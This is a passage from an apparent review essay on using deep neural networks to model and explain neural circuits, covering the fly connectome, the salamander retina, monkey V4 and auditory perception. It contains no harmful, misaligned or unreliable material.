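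The upward and downward groups differed in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, so a bright edge triggers inhibition from only one side. In the downward group, the two cell types had swapped preferences, so the inhibition came from the wrong side. The wiring allowed both solutions because it contains inhibition on both sides.

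Lappalainen and colleagues chose among the copies by task performance. For most comparisons they focused on the ten best, and for T4c on the group with the lowest average error. That was the upward group, with an error of 5.297, against 5.316 for the downward group and 5.357 for the group with no preference. They also found that copies with lower error had more realistic direction selectivity (a correlation of 0.60), and suggested that task error might indicate which copies to trust.

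But the errors of the upward and downward groups differ by less than half a percent. This is to be expected, because the researchers randomly flipped and rotated the clips during training. The task therefore favoured no direction, and the decoder could learn to read T4c as a signal for downward motion as easily as for upward motion. The correlation doesn't help either, because it measures how strongly cells prefer one direction over the opposite one, and a cell that prefers exactly the wrong direction can still score perfectly.

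*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii, 2026) tested the method by training new sets of copies under nominally identical conditions. The groups with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings, and small changes in error could reorder the groups. Dhawan checked the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in the original 50 copies. Of the 400 directions, 190 were within 45° of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The wiring and the task clearly carry information about direction, but a neuroscientist who picked one copy and one of these subtypes at random would be misled more often than not.

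### How many neurons to record

Recording from one cell type can constrain a model's predictions for others where the task does not. Lappalainen and colleagues showed that if an experimenter measures only T4c's preferred direction and discards the copies of the model that predict it incorrectly, the remaining copies also make correct predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of how much measured wiring constrains a model's neural activity. They used one simulated network, the teacher, in place of a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual cells, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity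 of the remaining neurons in the two networks. Two of their teachers used real fly wiring, one from a larva's circuits for movement and the other from the adult system that tracks which way the fly is facing.

The student needed recordings from a small number of neurons to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing together. If every neuron's activity is a mixture of the same three signals, the dimensionality is three, whether the network has a hundred neurons or a hundred thousand. A large network may therefore need no more recordings than a small one. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record next.

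Without the connectome, the student could match the neurons it was trained on and still fail to predict the rest, probably because there are too many unknowns. A network of 100 cells, each with two unknown properties, has 200 unknowns if the wiring is known. If it isn't, up to 10,000 connection strengths are also unknown, and a few recordings can't determine most of them.

Lappalainen and colleagues ran a related simulation with networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained new networks that were given the connections of an original network but not the connection strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when the originals had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when they had 80%. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, so the result for sparse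 networks is encouraging. However, both simulations used the right kind of model, and only its parameters were unknown. A fly's brain also has electrical synapses and chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and adjusting the 734 parameters cannot represent these.

### Does the real wiring do better?

Researchers often test whether wiring matters by randomising it. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a network built on the connectome of an adult fly and trained to recognise colours, shapes and numbers of objects. The network performed better than others with the same number of neurons and synapses but randomised wiring. This suggests that the fly's wiring suits vision, but it doesn't show that the network uses that wiring the way the fly does.

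Such comparisons can also mislead. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu (2026) points out that modellers often adjust a model's unmeasured properties until it works with the real wiring, then give the same values to the shuffled versions. In the fly's visual network, a mirror image of the real wiring can detect motion almost as well as the original with suitable parameters. With the parameters learned for the real wiring, however, it did worse than wiring with shuffled positions in all 50 copies. Anyone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the mirrored wiring detects motion poorly.

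Liu compared real and shuffled wiring in a model of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns about smells. The model was more accurate by 0.09 with one set of real connections than with a shuffled version, even when each wiring had its own best parameters. When Liu allowed only parameters consistent with independent measurements, the model was less accurate with the real wiring by the same amount. At the value that brain imaging suggests for the most important parameter, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Flies do learn about smells, so something was wrong with the model. Other conclusions held in every version of the test, including that learning improves when separate cells signal reward and punishment.

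The wiring map can also contain errors. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, compared nine reconstructions, from four flies, of the circuit that tracks the fly's heading. Differences between reconstructions of the same fly could be as large as differences between flies, and a network trained on one reconstruction could fail when the researchers moved it to another. The synapse counts that tightly constrain the visual network may therefore constrain parts of it incorrectly.

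### A match for every cell, but no short account

In *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* (2024), Lappalainen contrasts the fly network with the "black boxes" of commercial AI and their billions of parameters. The contrast is fair in one respect, because every unit in the network has a counterpart in the fly. A researcher can silence Mi4 in the network to predict the effect, then silence it in a living fly to check. Green's complaint about unit 123 doesn't apply, since each unit is included because the fly has that cell.

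But knowing what every part corresponds to doesn't provide a short description of what the parts do together. To find a small set of connections that would be enough to reproduce a copy's response to motion, Dhawan measured the effect of removing each of the 604 kinds of connection in ten copies, then kept the most important kinds and switched off the rest. It took a median of 320 kinds to reproduce a copy's responses to at least six of eight test clips.

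Dhawan also tried keeping whole cell types. With only the 32 types in the textbook account of motion detection active, T4 and T5 kept most of their tuning in just 4 of the 50 copies. A search that added types one at a time to a smaller core succeeded in 25 copies. Mi1 was in every successful set, but the other members varied. Silencing both T4 and T5 almost abolished the response to motion in 40 copies but left it largely intact in two.

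These tests are harsh because switching off a cell also removes the steady background input it gives to others, and a circuit can fail for that reason even if the textbook account is correct. The textbook account is that fast excitation arrives before slower inhibition. It is short and helps to explain T4 in the best-performing copies of the network. But experimenters had already worked it out from flies, so its success here doesn't show that researchers could have found it by studying the network.

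The network mostly adds hypotheses, for example that neighbouring T4 cells with the same preferred direction strengthen each other's responses, and that a cell type called TmY3 may belong to a separate pathway for detecting motion. Experimenters can test both in flies. If every such prediction were right, premise 3 would no longer be much of a problem for this network, but neuroscientists would still have to find a description of its 45,669 cells that a person could hold in mind. For the retina, they have looked for a similar description by analysing the parts of trained networks.

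## Retina and area V4: taking networks apart and making them smaller

Some neuroscientists raise the black-box objection against their own networks. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) asked whether they were replacing a biological circuit with a deep network "without understanding either". They responded by taking apart a network that predicts the output of a salamander's retina. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) modelled neurons in V4, an area midway along the monkey's visual pathway, and shrank their network until they could examine all of it.

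### The linear-nonlinear model

For cells early in the visual pathway, neuroscientists have long used an encoding model with two steps, called the linear-nonlinear model:

response = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each x is the brightness of one part of the image at one recent moment, measured as a difference from grey. The weights w make up the model's filter, and the function f is zero below a threshold and increases above it. Suppose the filter has a weight of 1 at its centre and −¼ at each of four surrounding points. A bright spot on the centre alone gives a sum of 1, and equal light on all five points gives 0. The model therefore responds to small spots but not to even light, as a picture of the filter would show.

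The linear-nonlinear model works well for some simple stimuli, such as a screen that flickers evenly at a fixed contrast. It fails when a cell's response depends on details that a single sum cancels out. For example, when an experimenter repeatedly swaps the light and dark bars of a striped pattern, some ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, fire at every swap. In the model, if one swap raises the sum, the next must lower it, so the model predicts firing only at every other swap.

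Real ganglion cells can fire at both because they collect signals from smaller units. Each unit has its own threshold, so a fall in one doesn't cancel a rise in another. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, added one layer of such units and predicted ganglion cells' firing 53% better. The plain model is also inadequate for natural scenes, and for neurons in V4 and IT. Chirimuuta described this trade-off.

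### A network for the salamander's retina

The retina's light-detecting cells pass signals to the ganglion cells through interneurons, mainly bipolar and amacrine cells. Signals cross three strong thresholds on the way, so Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues used a three-layer convolutional network in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023). The first two layers each have eight filters, or "cell types", repeated across the image. Eight was the smallest number they tried that gave close to the best predictions.

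The researchers trained the network on ganglion cells' responses to 50 minutes of natural images, jittered to imitate small eye movements. Its predictions for new images were nearly as accurate as the cells' variability allowed. They then showed the network artificial stimuli that physiologists had used for decades, none of which had appeared in training. It reproduced nearly all the effects they tested. For instance, its output cells fired in a burst when a moving bar suddenly reversed, as real ganglion cells do.

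The training images mattered a great deal. Networks trained on random flickering patterns reproduced several of these effects weakly or not at all. Networks trained on jittered natural images failed to distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene, because those images contained only the second kind of motion. New networks trained on films of swimming fish could tell the difference. Here a richer set of training images ruled out some wrong solutions, contrary to premise 3 of the objection, that training leaves the solution free.

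### The response to a missing flash

If an experimenter flashes a light 6 to 12 times a second, a ganglion cell responds weakly to each flash. When the flashes stop, it fires a much larger burst at about the time it would have responded to the next one. The burst comes later if the flashes were slower, so the retina must somehow keep a trace of the interval between them.

Neuroscientists had two explanations for this. One was that bipolar cells oscillate in time with the flashes, but recordings suggest that they don't adjust their rhythm to match. The other combined an ON pathway, which responds to brightening, with an OFF pathway, which responds to darkening. In that model, the start of the burst shifted with the interval but its peak did not, whereas in the retina the peak shifts too.

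The network also produced the burst, and Tanaka and colleagues set out to discover how. They began with attribution, which means scoring how much each internal unit contributes to a response. They considered what happens as the stimulus fades in from a grey screen, and calculated how much a small rise in a unit's activity would raise the output at each stage of the fade. The average of these slopes, multiplied by the unit's final activity u, is its contribution:

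contribution = average slope × u

Suppose the output is u₁ − u₂ − 1 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A stimulus produces u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 1, so the output is 1. Halfway through the fade, the activities are 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is about to rise above zero. The slope for u₁ is therefore 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, an average of ½, so u₁ contributes ½ × 3 = 1.5. The slope for u₂ averages −½, so u₂ contributes −½ × 1 = −0.5. The contributions add up to 1, the actual output, and with this method they always add up to the output, whatever the stimulus.

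The first layer has 8 × 36 × 36 = 10,368 units, each with its own score, which is too many to interpret. But a flash lights the whole screen evenly, so all 1,296 units with the same filter have the same activity, and Tanaka and colleagues could add their contributions together. This left eight scores, one for each cell type. A moving bar looks the same all along its length, so adding contributions in that direction leaves 288 scores. They kept only the cell types with large contributions and connected them directly to the output, using the average slopes as connection strengths.

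Three cell types were enough to explain the response to the missing flash. An OFF type produced the small responses to the flashes, and two ON types produced the burst. One of the ON types responds early, but its response has a long tail, so it adds up the effects of several flashes and contributes more when they come quickly. The other responds later and only to the last flash, so it contributes about the same amount whatever the flash rate. After fast flashes, the early contribution is large and makes the burst peak earlier, while after slow ones the late contribution dominates. This explanation passes de Regt's test, since anyone who knows it can foresee that the timing of the burst would depend less on the interval between flashes if the early type were missing.

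Maheswaranathan and colleagues, including Tanaka, later applied the same method and found a different set of three cell types, two OFF and one ON. In this version, one OFF type and the ON type produce the burst, and the balance between two cell types still sets its timing. A small network with only these three pathways reproduced the main features of the response.

Tanaka and colleagues had suggested that reduced circuits might turn out the same whichever network researchers started from. The general mechanism stayed the same, but the cell types changed, which matters to an experimenter deciding which cells to silence. Both versions are consistent with drug experiments suggesting that the burst requires ON bipolar cells.

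The researchers also revised their account of a simpler effect, in which ganglion cells fire sooner after a large drop in brightness than after a small one. In the 2019 account, a fast OFF pathway excites the cell and a slower ON pathway cuts the excitation short. This matched a published theory, and Tanaka and colleagues took the match as a sign that their method finds real mechanisms. In the 2023 account, both pathways carry excitation and inhibition with different timing. This better fits an older experiment in which blocking the ON pathway left the effect intact in the OFF pathway. The published theory was incomplete, so matching it was weaker evidence for the method than it had seemed.

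### Comparing units with interneurons

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the network's units with 43 interneurons recorded in other retinas to find out whether the network worked like a retina inside. They showed the same random checkerboard patterns to the retinas and the network, then looked for the unit whose activity correlated best with that of each interneuron. They had trained the network only on ganglion cells, so nothing in the training had pushed its units to resemble interneurons.

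The best-matching units resembled the interneurons about as closely as the interneurons resembled their own best matches among the other recorded cells. This is stronger evidence than the fitted comparisons with IT neurons, because a single unit had to match by itself. Retraining from different starting values produced similar units, and the units that best matched real cells tended to reappear in networks trained on other retinas. The fly networks were much less consistent.

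However, the researchers had mostly recorded OFF cells, so they had little evidence about the ON cells in their explanation of the missing flash. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, where bipolar cells would be expected. The salamander's retina has more than 50 types of interneuron, compared with 16 in the network. Most real interneurons either excite or inhibit the cells they contact, while a unit in the network can do both.

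A unit can also behave like an interneuron without having the same effect on the output. An experimenter could check this by silencing the corresponding cells in a living retina and seeing whether the burst changes as the network predicts. Premise 3 is now less worrying for the retina because dissecting the network produces hypotheses specific enough to test this way.

### Shrinking a network for V4

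V4 neurons respond to curves, textures, colours and other features, and nobody has a wiring map of V4 like the fly's. Cowley and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter network to predict these neurons' responses, then produced small models with about 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy. Both figures come from the 2026 *Nature* paper, and the more detailed V4 figures below come from the 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*.

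The researchers recorded from three macaques through grids of 96 electrodes. The monkeys looked at a dot while images appeared for a tenth of a second each. A typical session covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images, and 44 sessions gave about 78,000 different images for training. The researchers alternated recording with training. For some sessions, they trained several networks on the data so far and chose the images for which the networks' predictions differed most, since the monkeys' responses to those would be the most informative.

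The large network had two stages. The first was part of ResNet50, a network already trained to recognise objects. The second was a collection of smaller networks, which Cowley and colleagues trained on the responses of the monkeys' neurons and whose predictions they averaged. For the median neuron, the large network predicted 60% of the variation that was not random noise. The best object-recognition network they compared, ResNet50 with a linear mapping, predicted 45%.

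To shrink the network, they first used distillation, training a small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. They ran 12 million photographs through the large network, recorded its predictions, and trained a five-layer network on them. Then they pruned the small network by repeatedly removing the filters that contributed least and retraining what remained. They stopped when its performance was 5% below the large network's. They did this separately for each neuron. The median finished model had 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large network, and all its filters fit in one diagram. These models predicted 55% of the variation for the median neuron.

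Matthew Smith, one of the researchers, says in Pecchia's *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision* that "we don't need massive, complicated networks to understand what individual neurons are doing", but his group needed such a network to find the small models. When they trained the small five-layer network directly on the recordings, it predicted only 11% of the variation.

The direct attempt failed because the small network had too little data. The researchers treated the neurons in each session as new, so they typically had about 2,000 noisy responses for any one neuron. Even a finished small model has about 12,000 parameters, enough to fit the noise in those responses without learning what the neuron responds to. The large network, by contrast, built on features that ResNet50 had already learned from labelled photographs. Its second stage shared most of its parameters across all the sessions,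 so it could learn from every neuron at once. Averaging across the individual networks also cancelled some of their errors. Once trained, the large network could give noiseless predictions for as many images as the researchers wanted.

The researchers never had to understand the large network, because they used it as a stand-in for the monkey and could keep testing it long after an animal would have tired. It was useful because it was easy to experiment on, an advantage that premise 1 leaves out. The result also shows that a solution may be much smaller than the network needed to find it. Someone who looked only at the 60 million parameters would have greatly overestimated the complexity of the neurons' responses.

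### Tests on live neurons

A small model that copies a large one could also copy its mistakes, so Cowley and colleagues tested the small models on real neurons in later sessions. They used the models to pick, from 500,000 photographs, those that should make each neuron fire most. These raised firing to about 2.4 times its average for randomly chosen images. Images that the researchers synthesised to produce the strongest possible response raised it to about 2.5 times that average. The models had predicted a bigger advantage for the synthetic images, so they overestimated the responses to images unlike natural photographs.

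In a more demanding test, the researchers made hard-to-see changes to photographs, altering the pixels by an average of 4% of the full brightness range. The models predicted that some changes would make a neuron fire much more and others much less. On average, the first kind raised firing by 84% and the second lowered it by 33%. A photograph can be altered slightly in countless ways, so changes based on a model that relied on the wrong features would probably have had little effect on the neuron. This was a severe test, in Mayo's sense, of whether the models responded to the same features as the neurons.

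It did not test whether the models worked the same way inside. Distillation also selects for correct outputs, so premise 3 applies to it too. A small model might solve the problem differently from the large network, which might solve it differently from the monkey. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem suggests that networks with few spare units have less room to differ, but it compares networks of the same design, and a monkey's visual pathway differs in design from a stack of five convolutional layers.

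### A detector for small dots

Nearly all the small models had many filters in the first three layers and far fewer in the last two. The early filters were similar across models, which differed mainly in how their later layers combined them. Cowley and colleagues call this combining step consolidation. To test the idea, they made all the models share their first three layers, and accuracy levelled off at about 50 filters per layer. They therefore suggest that V4 neurons with very different preferences may draw on the same cells in V1 and V2, the areas before V4, and differ only in how those cells connect to them. Researchers could test this by tracing the connections.

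They then examined one model that responded most strongly to three or four small dots, although none of its filters was shaped like a dot. To find the source of this preference, they switched filters off and checked whether the model still distinguished small dots from large ones. It still did with as many as 40 of the 54 filters in the third layer switched off, so they concentrated on the filters that mattered most.

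Four of these filters each respond to a different corner of a dot, and their outputs are shifted towards its centre. Suppose each produces an output of 1, and the next step passes on only what exceeds 2. For a small dot, all four outputs land in the same place and add up to 4, so a signal gets through. For a large dot, they land in four separate places, each with an output of only 1, so nothing gets through. Two other filters respond to long edges, which large dots have, and suppress the response further. Tiny dots produce too little activity to get through.

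Critics of deep networks ask for short descriptions like this one, which gives each of the six filters a clear role. The researchers also confirmed that V4 contains neurons that respond to dots in this way, but they have not shown that those neurons use the same circuit.

Cowley and colleagues have greatly narrowed the gap between the accurate model and the one people can understand, but Chirimuuta could still defend her trade-off. The small model predicts nearly as well as the large one, but with about 12,000 parameters it is not a short description. The account of the corners and edges is short, but it explains only this model's preference for dots of a certain size. Some of the remaining filters probably deal with background texture or the number of dots. Cowley and colleagues also did not measure how well the short account predicts responses to photographs.

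Both models leave roughly 40% or more of the predictable variation unexplained for the median neuron. They predict only how many times a neuron fires in a tenth of a second while a monkey looks at still images. The V4 circuitry they miss may be more complicated than the part they capture. Pecchia reports that the researchers are now extending the models to video.

Cowley and colleagues also compressed their models of V1 and IT heavily, and regard this as evidence of a general computational principle of the visual cortex. The IT result is more surprising, because IT neurons respond to the most complex features. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, a study of human brain scans, found that compressed networks predicted activity in some visual areas better than uncompressed ones. But engineers had already compressed object-recognition networks without losing accuracy,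 which inspired Cowley and colleagues. Compression may therefore work partly because trained networks are usually larger than necessary, whatever they model. The shared early filters and the consolidation step are more specific evidence about the brain.

### Network size as a measure of complexity

The size of the smallest network that reproduces a system's behaviour might measure how complex that behaviour is. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried this with a detailed simulation of a single pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. The simulation solves thousands of equations for the voltage along the cell's branches. Its makers know every equation, but it is still very hard to understand. Each network received the same inputs as the simulated neuron and had to predict, for every millisecond, whether the neuron would fire.

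The first test used a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs as their effects fade and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with one hidden unit reproduced it almost perfectly, and the network's weights showed how quickly the effects fade. The pyramidal neuron required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. In 99.1% of comparisons, this network gave a higher score to a millisecond in which the neuron fired than to one in which it didn't.

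To find the source of the complexity, the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation. These receptors, found at some synapses, let through more current when the surrounding part of the cell is already active, so one input can change the effect of its neighbours. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. Even if nobody can follow the seven-layer network, this comparison shows which part of the neuron makes its behaviour hard to reproduce. For a single branch with nine synapses, four hidden units were enough, and the researchers could interpret all four. One responded when inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

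ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, puts the size of the network for the whole neuron at 600 to 900 artificial units. In Medical Xpress (2021), Idan Segev suggests comparing neurons by the number of layers they require, so that a neuron needing nine layers would have more processing power than one needing seven. But the number of layers is a poor measure on its own, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, as Storrs and Kriegeskorte explain in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019). Layer counts are meaningful only for a given width, type of network and level of accuracy. The accuracy required matters a great deal. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts earlier work which found that two layers were enough to predict a simulated pyramidal neuron's average firing rate.

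Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives only an upper bound, because their training may have missed a smaller network. The V4 study shows how loose such a bound can be, since distillation and pruning reduced a network from 60 million parameters to about 12,000.

Comparing network sizes is safer than relying on absolute sizes, provided that researchers search equally hard in each case. The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is one example. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* provides another, finding that very deep networks predict a mouse's visual neurons no better than shallower ones. This fits the mouse's simpler visual pathway. Researchers who study behaviour make similar comparisons with tiny recurrent networks.

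### Testing the methods themselves

Neuroscientists use many of the same methods on networks as on brains, including switching parts off, recording what single units respond to, and looking for a few patterns that summarise the activity of many units. They rarely check whether these methods lead to true conclusions. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes checking them on deep networks. A researcher would apply a method to a network, form a hypothesis about how the network works, and test it with an experiment on the same network. That experiment is often impossible in a living brain.

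In one of Lindsay's examples, a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits despite visual noise. Suppose a method separates the network's activity into patterns that carry the digit's identity and patterns that carry the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. If accuracy doesn't improve, the method's account of the network is plausible but false. Lindsay wants researchers to decide in advance which methods and networks they will test, and to publish the failures too.

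Lindsay argues that researchers who test a method on a system they already understand may steer towards the known answer without noticing. The 2019 account of how the retina responds to drops in brightness suggests a related danger, since its agreement with an accepted theory made it look more secure than it was. Lindsay's use of networks to test methods also doesn't depend on premise 3, because a good method should work on both the network and the brain and reveal any difference between their solutions.

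Such tests have already given neuroscientists reason to doubt their long-held assumption that a neuron with a strong preference for one stimulus is important for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of networks in which the strength of units' preferences had little to do with how well the networks performed, and in some cases strong preferences went with worse performance.

A method that works on a network may still fail on a brain, where researchers can record only a small fraction of the cells. A fair test would therefore hide most of the network's units from the researcher. Some methods can't transfer at all. Tanaka's attribution, for example, requires the slope of the output with respect to every unit, which researchers can easily calculate in a network but can't measure throughout a living retina.

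In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had already tried standard methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the chip from an early home computer. They simulated the chip running three video games, including Donkey Kong, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors performed a simple operation that wasn't specific to any game, though a neuroscientist might have concluded from the result that some were dedicated to Donkey Kong. The other methods also found patterns in the chip's activity but didn't reveal how it processes information.

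Lindsay thinks deep networks are a better testing ground than a chip because they are more like brains, but cites Jonas and Kording's chip study as a reason for concern about the field's methods. That study is also a warning about the dot detector, because the researchers found its important filters by switching filters off. They went further than Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist, though, by explaining how the filters' outputs combine and why large dots produce little response. Removing a part can show that a system needs it, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues had a stronger check. They built a separate network from the three pathways they had identified and found that it still responded to the missing flash, which showed that those pathways were enough to produce the response.

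Both groups had to look inside a trained network to learn from it. Researchers who study hearing have instead learned from networks by changing the sounds and tasks used in training and observing how the results change.

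## Hearing: learning from how a network was trained

In an ordinary room, most sounds reach a listener several times, first directly and then as echoes from the walls. People still hear a single handclap from one place. Josh McDermott's group at MIT has used deep networks to find the reasons for traits like this one, mostly without examining the networks' inner workings. The researchers train a network on a hearing task, then give it the tests that psychologists give to human listeners. They then train new copies with a different simulated ear or in a different sound environment, and see which human-like traits disappear.

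The method grew out of the ideal observer, a model that makes the best possible use of the information a sense organ provides. If people and an ideal observer have the same weaknesses, those weaknesses may come from limits on the information rather than a defect in the brain. But researchers can derive ideal observers only for simple tasks, such as telling two pure tones apart. They can't write down all the probabilities involved in hearing a voice across a noisy kitchen. A network can learn that task from examples, though nobody can prove that its solution is the best possible.

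### A world without echoes

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly earlier and slightly louder than it reaches the left. The folds of the outer ear also alter the balance of frequencies, depending on how high up the source is. Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, trained networks to locate sounds from these cues, using no human judgements in the training. They simulated five rooms, placed natural sounds at known positions with background noise at others, and calculated what would reach the ears of a standard acoustic mannequin. According to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*, they used more than 400 sounds, tried about 1,500 architectures and kept the ten best.

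The networks located sounds in recordings from a real conference room about as accurately as people do. They also had some of the same weaknesses. People who wear moulds that change the shape of their ears can still tell whether a sound comes from the left or the right, but they become bad at judging how high up its source is. The networks had the same trouble when Francl and McDermott gave them sounds filtered through other people's ears.

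The clearest result concerns the precedence effect. When two loudspeakers click a very short time apart, people hear one click, coming from the loudspeaker that clicked first. Researchers had long suspected that this is an adaptation to echoes. Suppose a friend speaks from 3 metres away on the left, and the sound also bounces off a wall on the right, travelling 5 metres in all. At 343 metres per second, the direct sound arrives after 8.7 milliseconds and the echo after 14.6. A listener who gave both equal weight would place the friend somewhere in between. An echo always takes a longer path than the direct sound, so it makes sense to judge the friend's position by the sound that arrives first.

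The networks did this too. When clicks came from 45° to the left and 45° to the right at the same moment, the networks placed the sound in the middle. With a short delay between the clicks, they gave the position of the first. At longer delays people hear two separate clicks, but the networks could output only one position and gave the average of the two.

Francl and McDermott then trained networks in three altered worlds. One had no echoes, one had no background noise, and one had artificial sounds, each confined to a narrow band of frequencies. The precedence effect vanished in the echo-free world and remained largely intact in the other two. This is good evidence for the old hypothesis, because removing echoes removed the trait that the hypothesis tied to them. Training on the artificial sounds disrupted a different trait, the effect of swapping ears, presumably because networks trained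 only on narrow bands of frequencies never learned to use the outer ear's cues to height. All three groups of networks were also worse than the originals at locating sounds in the real conference room. The same experiment could not be run on people, because nobody could raise a child without echoes.

The networks also made predictions about sounds that nobody had tested on people. Their median error was about 1° for one reed instrument and 40° for one instrument played with mallets. The pandemic stopped the planned experiment with human listeners, so Francl put on a blindfold, spun in a rotating chair and tried to point at the loudspeaker. He had trouble with the same instruments for which the networks made large errors, but this is weak evidence because he was the only listener and already knew the predictions.

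### Pitch and the sounds people hear

A sung or played note contains many frequencies at once, called harmonics. If the lowest, the fundamental, is 200 Hz (200 cycles per second), the others are multiples of it, at 400, 600, 800 Hz and so on. The fundamental counts as the first harmonic. The sound wave repeats every 5 milliseconds, and people hear a pitch of 200 Hz. They hear the same pitch if the 200 Hz component is missing, because the wave formed by the remaining harmonics still repeats every 5 milliseconds. But their pitch judgements become much less precise when all the low-numbered harmonics are missing.

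The traditional explanation for this loss of precision lies in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. It acts as a row of filters, each tuned to a different frequency, which separate the low harmonics of a note but blur the high ones together. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott tested this explanation in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics* (2021). They passed 2.1 million 50-millisecond clips of speech and musical instruments, mixed with background noise, through a detailed simulation of the ear. They then trained 400 network architectures to identify the fundamental from the simulated nerve activity, choosing among 700 possibilities between 80 and 1,000 Hz. They focused on the ten most accurate.

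They then ran five classic experiments on the networks, using artificial tones that had not appeared in training. The networks reproduced the main human result in all five. Like people, they judged pitch precisely only when a tone contained low-numbered harmonics.

Next, the researchers changed the simulated ear and trained the networks again. If blurring in the cochlea caused the loss of precision, sharper filters should have let the networks use higher harmonics. But halving or doubling the width of the filters made almost no difference. The networks still became imprecise once the lowest harmonic in a tone was about the sixth. The same happened with an artificial cochlea that separated all the harmonics equally well.

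Changing the sounds had a much larger effect. Speech and music usually have more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. Saddler and colleagues trained networks on artificial tones with the opposite balance, leaving the simulated ear unchanged. These networks judged pitch well from high harmonics and badly from low ones, almost exactly the reverse of the human pattern (a correlation of −0.98). The human ear therefore provides enough information to judge pitch from high harmonics. People are probably bad at it because the sounds around them seldom require it.

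Background noise in training also mattered. Networks trained without it were much worse at judging the pitch of tones with missing low harmonics. Without noise, nothing drowns out the lowest harmonics, so a network can rely on them.

The networks' pitch judgements did depend on phase locking, the tendency of nerve fibres from the cochlea to fire at the same point in each cycle of a sound wave. The simulated fibres did this up to about 3,000 Hz, as human ones probably do. When Saddler and colleagues lowered that limit, the networks judged pitch less precisely and less like people. Raising it to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz changed little.

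### Timing, attention and everyday sounds

The brain may not need such precise timing for everything it does with sound. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, trained networks on three tasks with phase locking limited to 50, 320, 1,000 or 3,000 Hz.

| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Limits that gave the most human-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|
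| Locating sounds | Average error rose by 6.4° | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy fell by 10.5% | 320 Hz and above |
| Recognising words | Accuracy fell by 2.1% | 320 Hz and above |

Networks with timing above 1,000 Hz located natural sounds no better than networks without it, so using it would have given the brain little evolutionary advantage, and people seem not to use it. Accuracy explains word recognition less well. Networks with the 50 Hz limit behaved noticeably less like people, which suggests that people use finer timing to recognise words, but the finer timing made the networks only slightly more accurate.

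These results could help people with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly and generally do not reproduce the fine timing of its normal activity. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* uses the same method, training networks on either normal nerve activity or the activity an implant produces.

Other recent work extends the method to new abilities. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to recognise the words of one chosen talker. The network could turn features of the sound up or down, much as attention seems to do in the brain, and the researchers used it to explain when people can follow one voice and when they fail. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes networks that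 assign probabilities to a range of possible answers, so that researchers can compare the networks' uncertainty with people's confidence.

Alavilli and McDermott (2026), in *From sound to source*, trained networks to recognise everyday sounds in scenes with several sources. The networks came close to human accuracy, and those trained on larger datasets better matched human behaviour and brain responses. Among the best networks for recognising photographs, by contrast, those with greater accuracy had no longer been better at predicting brain responses.

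### Does this answer "why" questions?

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) argue in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* that networks can help explain why brains work as they do, a question neuroscientists ask less often than how brains work. If a network trained only to do a task well develops a human trait, optimising for the task is enough to produce that trait. On this view, people have the trait because evolution or learning optimised them for the same task.

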